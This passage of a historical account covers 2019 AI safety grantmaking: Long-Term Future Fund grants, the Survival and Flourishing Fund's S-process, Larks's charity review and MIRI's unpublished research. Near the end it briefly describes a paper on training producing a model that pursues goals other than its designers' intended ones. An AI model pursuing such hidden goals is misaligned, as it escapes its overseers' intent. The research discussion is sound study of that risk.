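CEA approved 21 of the 23 recommendations, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) puts the money paid at $875,150. CEA had not decided about the olympiad books when a private donor offered to pay for them. CEA rejected the $20,000 grant to the person between jobs because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application then funded it.

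A commenter in the April thread estimated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, would not have found support without the fund, counting all but the grants to CFAR, MIRI and Ought. Yet two of the 20 did find other donors, and another fund was sharing the cost of a third, a postdoctoral post at Harvard. CEA's own grants programme had considered supporting the AI Safety Camp, and one of the forecasting projects already had money from BERI and CEA. Excluding those five leaves 15 grants worth $523,150, or 57% of the money recommended.

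Even that figure is a guess, since nobody knows how many of the 15 would have found a donor eventually. But the private donors may have relied on the fund's vetting when they stepped in, so the managers could have influenced where money went without paying it out themselves.

### August and November

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants worth $415,697. The largest was $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone to study how near-term and long-term AI policy are connected. The AI Safety Camp received $41,000, and Sören Mindermann received $36,982 for a doctorate at Oxford that included AI strategy. Habryka estimated very roughly that the round was 25% less cost-effective than April's.

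Whittlestone was another grantee he supported despite doubts about the field. Alongside the grant, he published a long critique of a paper by two Cambridge researchers that called for closer links between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. He thought such links would confuse the issues and draw long-term safety into existing political fights. Whittlestone welcomed the grant and offered to discuss the disagreement.

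The Long-Term Future Fund's forum post gives the August total as $439,197, which is $23,500 more than the total on the fund's own page. Yet the post lists one grant, for fiction about existential risk, at $13,500, while the page lists it at $20,000. The post's 13 grants add up to $409,197, exactly $30,000 less than its stated total. A $30,000 grant may have been dropped from the list before publication without anyone correcting the total, but nobody explained the difference in the comments.

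In November the managers recommended about a dozen more grants, worth a little under half a million dollars. Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000 to move into AI safety research, and John Wentworth received $30,000 to work on a theory of abstraction. A commenter on the August grants had named Wentworth among the people who wrote well about alignment online but had no grant, and Habryka had replied that few such people applied.

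### How the grants turned out

In June 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an outside evaluation. He searched briefly for public evidence of each grantee's work and compared it with what he would have expected from the grant. He rated 23 grants, leaving out cases where he saw a conflict of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
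| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than expected | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, 11 did at least as well as he expected. That is respectable for a fund that set out to back unproven people, but the evidence is weak. Sempere made the ratings alone and searched only public information, which misses private research and advice. He also withheld his ratings of individuals to spare them distress, so outsiders could not check those ratings. Counting successes is also a poor way to judge this kind of funding, because one outstanding researcher could make up for a dozen failures.

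The fund later dropped its fixed rounds and began accepting applications all year. It also came to rely partly on paid staff, and most of its public explanations became much shorter than Habryka's. In 2023 Open Philanthropy agreed to match donations to the fund, while EA Funds tried to make its decisions more independent of Open Philanthropy. EA Funds had by then separated from CEA, and in 2025 the two organisations announced they would merge again.

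## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first rounds and Larks's review for donors

Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund relied on five volunteers who discussed most applications together. In the second half of 2019, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried to depend less on one group's shared opinion by asking several people to evaluate the same applicants and letting each direct part of the money. That December, Larks published a long review comparing organisations' research with their budgets, so that small donors could decide for themselves.

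### SFF's first two rounds

In the third quarter of 2019 SFF recommended $880,000 of its initial funding of about $2 million for six established organisations, none of which worked mainly on technical alignment research. 80,000 Hours received $280,000, LessWrong $260,000 and CFAR $110,000, so almost three quarters of the money paid for career advice, an online forum and reasoning workshops. The rest went to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston group that campaigned against autonomous weapons ($130,000), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ($60,000) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ($40,000).

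The next round was open to written applications. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019) announced a plan to give out $1 million to $2 million. A reminder, *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, said that not many people had applied so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) still lists slightly more than the planned maximum, with $920,000 from SFF and $1,090,000 directly from Tallinn shared among 20 recipients.

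| Recipient | From SFF | From Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| CFAR | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | – | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $40,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
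| AI Impacts | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Optimizing Awakening and Kindness (OAK) | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| Eleven others | $240,000 | $250,000 | $490,000 |

A good deal of this had little to do with AI. The largest recipient studied ways to lengthen life. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters planned for catastrophes that ruin harvests, the Charter Cities Institute promoted new cities with their own rules, and the Earth Law Center worked on environmental law. Including $20,000 for Jason Crawford, who wrote about technological progress, these grants came to $550,000, or 27% of the round. Ought, AI Impacts, the Median Group (which modelled when advanced AI might arrive) and a conference on AI ethics also received $550,000 in total. SFF's stated purpose, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, was broader than AI safety, so counting all of its 2019 grants as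 AI safety money gives too high a figure.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund later became a much larger channel for funding. It expected its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice its highest earlier estimate, with Dustin Moskovitz as a funder alongside Tallinn.

### How the S-process divided the money

The "S" stands for simulation. Six recommenders took part in the fourth-quarter round, and five agreed to be named: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. SFF's announcement describes a spreadsheet but gives few details of how it worked. Larks later filled in the mechanics from memory, probably with later rounds in mind:

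1. Each recommender reads applications and gives each applicant a marginal utility function, which states how valuable each further dollar would be, given what the applicant already receives.
2. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss them and revise their numbers.
3. Each funder does the same for the recommenders, stating how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. A simulation hands out the money $1,000 at a time. Each funder's next $1,000 goes to the recommender whom that funder values most at that point, and then to that recommender's highest-valued applicant. The values fall as the money goes out, and the simulation repeats the step.
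5. The funders look at the result and make final adjustments.

The simplest marginal utility function needs two numbers: the value of the first dollar, *a*, and the amount at which further money becomes useless, *b*. If the value falls in a straight line, the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth

*u*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *x*/*b*)

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar at 8 and thinks the applicant could use $200,000. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching 4 after $100,000 and zero after $200,000. The recommender can also use a curve, for instance to show that the first $50,000 matters much more than the rest. Only the relative sizes of one person's scores matter, so nobody gains influence by doubling every score.

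However, applicants can gain by asking for more. If the applicant above could use only $100,000, its next dollar after $50,000 would be worth 4, compared with 6 if it could use $200,000. A recommender can correct for this, but an organisation with a plausible plan for spending a lot still has an advantage over one that needs a modest sum.

An invented example shows why SFF did not average the scores. Two recommenders have $20,000 to give between them, too little to noticeably reduce the value of giving either applicant more. The first recommender scores applicant A at 9 and applicant B at 6, and the second scores A at 1 and B at 6. B has the higher average, 6 to 5, so a funder who followed the averages would give B everything. If each recommender directs $10,000 instead, the first gives it to A and the second gives it to B. SFF said the design generally favours projects that at least one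 recommender is excited to fund.

The S-process resembles the method of Open Philanthropy's committee. The committee averages the budgets its members propose, which is equivalent to letting each member spend an equal share of the money in their chosen proportions. The S-process also lets recommenders respond to what the others have already funded. If the second recommender has met all of B's needs, the first can fund another applicant instead. A recommender's final grants can therefore look odd, because they may leave out favourites that colleagues have already funded.

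Letting enthusiasts decide disadvantages applicants that many people like but nobody feels strongly about. SFF later tried to help them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes an artificial "mean recommender" that averaged everyone's functions and directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. Three organisations received money only through this average, including The Future Society, which received $97,000. They were in the position applicant B would have been in if no second recommender had ranked it first.

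### The veto and the overlapping judges

Any recommender in the 2019 round could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. A funder could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the round's list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to show all its own grants on its website eventually, without the S-process label, but made no such promise about Tallinn's. The list could therefore omit the most disputed grants, which other donors would have learned the most from. An outsider reading it cannot tell whether a missing organisation didn't apply, didn't impress anyone, or received money despite a recommender's objection.

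The list gave no reasons for the grants it included. In the comments on Larks's review, someone asked what OAK was and why SFF had supported it. Habryka replied that he had been a recommender but had not recommended that grant, and that a detailed answer would have to come from those who had. A commenter who had attended an OAK retreat thought OAK aimed to foster kindness in people likely to influence AI, and was surprised that SFF had given it more than the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. SFF had given OAK more from its own account, but the alliance received more in total once Tallinn's direct grant was included. This was easy to miss because the list split each recipient's money by source.

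Recommenders in the second half of 2021 unanimously gave up the veto. They thought anyone who had a veto and did not use it would appear to approve of the grant, and they preferred to publish everything.

Neither arrangement solves the problem of a grant that one person loves and others think harmful. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic tends to decide and may be the one who is mistaken, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund could veto a colleague's grant, while an SFF recommender could only withhold endorsement, argue against the grant, and hope the funders would step in at the end.

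The six recommenders were also less independent than their number suggests. Habryka and Zhu both managed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Critch had co-founded CFAR. SFF and Tallinn together gave CFAR $310,000 in the two rounds, after the Long-Term Future Fund had given it $150,000 in April. Another $260,000 for LessWrong, Habryka's own project, went through CFAR as its host charity. SFF did not publish which recommender directed which grant, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how much these ties affected the grants. Combining several people's judgements corrects individual mistakes, but it is much less effective against mistakes they share because they know the same people and read the same forums.

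### A review built on published work

Larks published the *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* on 19 December 2019. Rohin Shah summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter and called it a "mammoth post". The review covers 18 organisations, three funders, and research that appeared between December 2018 and November 2019. Larks read papers, described and judged many of them individually, and compared each organisation's output with its budget. He likened the job to GiveWell's work on health charities and to the work of a securities analyst.

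Larks had worked in institutional investment, and he distrusted the way he saw San Francisco Bay Area funders seek out and back brilliant individuals. He thought this favoured skilled talkers and the funders' friends. He accepted that judging organisations by past results is unfair to new ones, but thought people who knew the new organisations closely should fund them first. Donors who knew less could take over once there was a record to examine, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. On this view, the Long-Term Future Fund's risky grants to unknown people made sense for its managers, but most of its donors would have been unwise to make them directly.

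Larks also asked how urgently each organisation needed money. He divided its cash and pledged funding by its planned 2020 budget to estimate how many years it could continue without new donations.

| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6,000,000 | $6,800,000 | 1.4 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 | 2.2 |
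| Ought | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | $316,000 | $325,000 | 0.8 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $250,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 |

Larks doubted charities that said they needed much more than about 18 months of reserves. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, objected that short reserves could drive away senior people with families and mortgages. Another commenter thought that organisations short of money would be tempted to produce whatever would look impressive soonest, a temptation that is especially strong when donors judge organisations by the previous year's papers.

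Larks did not consistently favour larger or smaller organisations. He admired CHAI's research and its contact with mainstream machine learning, although its reserves made donations less urgent. He thought the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was not focused enough to merit donations for AI work, since its publications that year ranged from animal feed and climate diplomacy to moral philosophy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he had praised for doing a lot with little money, published less in 2019 despite hiring a second full-time employee. It attributed the drop to timing and a greater emphasis on quality.

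Ought had tried to break hard questions into small pieces that many people could answer separately. This seemed to work less well than it had hoped, and it then moved to the easier task of evaluating existing answers. Larks did not hold the disappointment against Ought, because learning early that an approach fails is useful.

Larks partly acknowledged the gaps in his method. He focused on papers because outreach is hard to measure, and AI Impacts told him that most of its work that year was still unpublished. He considered technical research much more valuable than strategic essays, but found the essays easier to judge because he was not an expert. Conflicts of interest also kept him from evaluating Open Philanthropy and SFF, so the review could not help a donor choose among all three funders. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to the next year's edition,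 approved of reading papers instead of counting them, but argued that it is hard to tell, even several years later, which research advanced the field.

### Where Larks gave

Larks wrote his donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his. He planned to give to CHAI, Ought, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and, for the first time, the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought highly of the research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but was not convinced that it needed more money.

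Larks had shared other donors' doubts about the Long-Term Future Fund under Beckstead. The new team's willingness to back small projects and Habryka's openness about the grants changed his mind. He still regretted that over a quarter of the money had gone to large organisations. Donors could assess those themselves, so he called that share a mild "tax" on people who donated in order to fund smaller projects. He was also generally sceptical of paying people to improve their skills.

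Larks was troubled that the managers had twice recommended the much-criticised grant to someone between jobs, and worried that the fund might provide comfortable positions for insiders. Habryka replied that the second recommendation was not a fresh endorsement. Legal and practical problems had delayed CEA's full evaluation until the next round, and he thought such problems should not count against an applicant. His reply addresses the complaint about resubmission but not the worry about insiders, which rested on the original decision.

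Larks's choices were less strict than his method. He gave the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute another year in case its low output was a matter of timing, and the Long-Term Future Fund was too new under its current managers to have much of a record. He stopped giving to MIRI, which had the longest record of the organisations he had supported.

### MIRI's unpublished research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it saw a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit for safety. It feared that insights into how capable agents work could help others build them before anyone knew how to make them safe. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether each one would be safe to publish.

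Larks took that reasoning seriously, because donors who insist on seeing everything push researchers either to reveal dangerous ideas or to avoid working on them. But he saw other possible explanations for an empty publication list. The researchers might have found nothing worth publishing, might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or might be doing something they did not want others to discover. MIRI's staff seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but talented people working in isolation have spent years on projects that came to nothing. Hiding the best work could also make newcomers think the field had produced little. Larks had given to MIRI for many years because he considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but he wrote that he could not "in good faith" do so again without more disclosure.

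An outsider could still learn something from what MIRI did publish. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which its researchers wrote with colleagues elsewhere, explained how training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which could differ from the goal its designers intended. Larks thought the paper was excellent. Two academic philosophers had raised objections to MIRI's theory of rational decision-making. Larks was unpersuaded by most of them, but he agreed that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they criticised. MIRI pointed out that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject. All this is decent evidence about the researchers' ability, but much weaker evidence about their unpublished projects, because MIRI chose what to release.

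Outsiders could check MIRI's finances more easily. A commenter calculated that $6 million for 18 staff came to about $333,000 each and asked where the money was going. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, or $200,000 each, and that spending had risen mainly because the team had doubled in size. The $6 million also covered rent and other costs. The commenter then estimated average pay for 2020 at about $142,000, and the officer agreed that this was reasonably close. The exchange cleared up the suspicion of extravagance but left open whether the research was succeeding.

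In his 2018 review, Larks had suggested that major donors could read MIRI's secret research and vouch for it to everyone else, but he did not know of any such arrangement. Open Philanthropy did not say whether MIRI had shown unpublished results to Open Philanthropy's committee, so small donors could not tell whether the committee's 2019 grant reflected an inspection of the secret work or the same trust that MIRI was asking of everyone.
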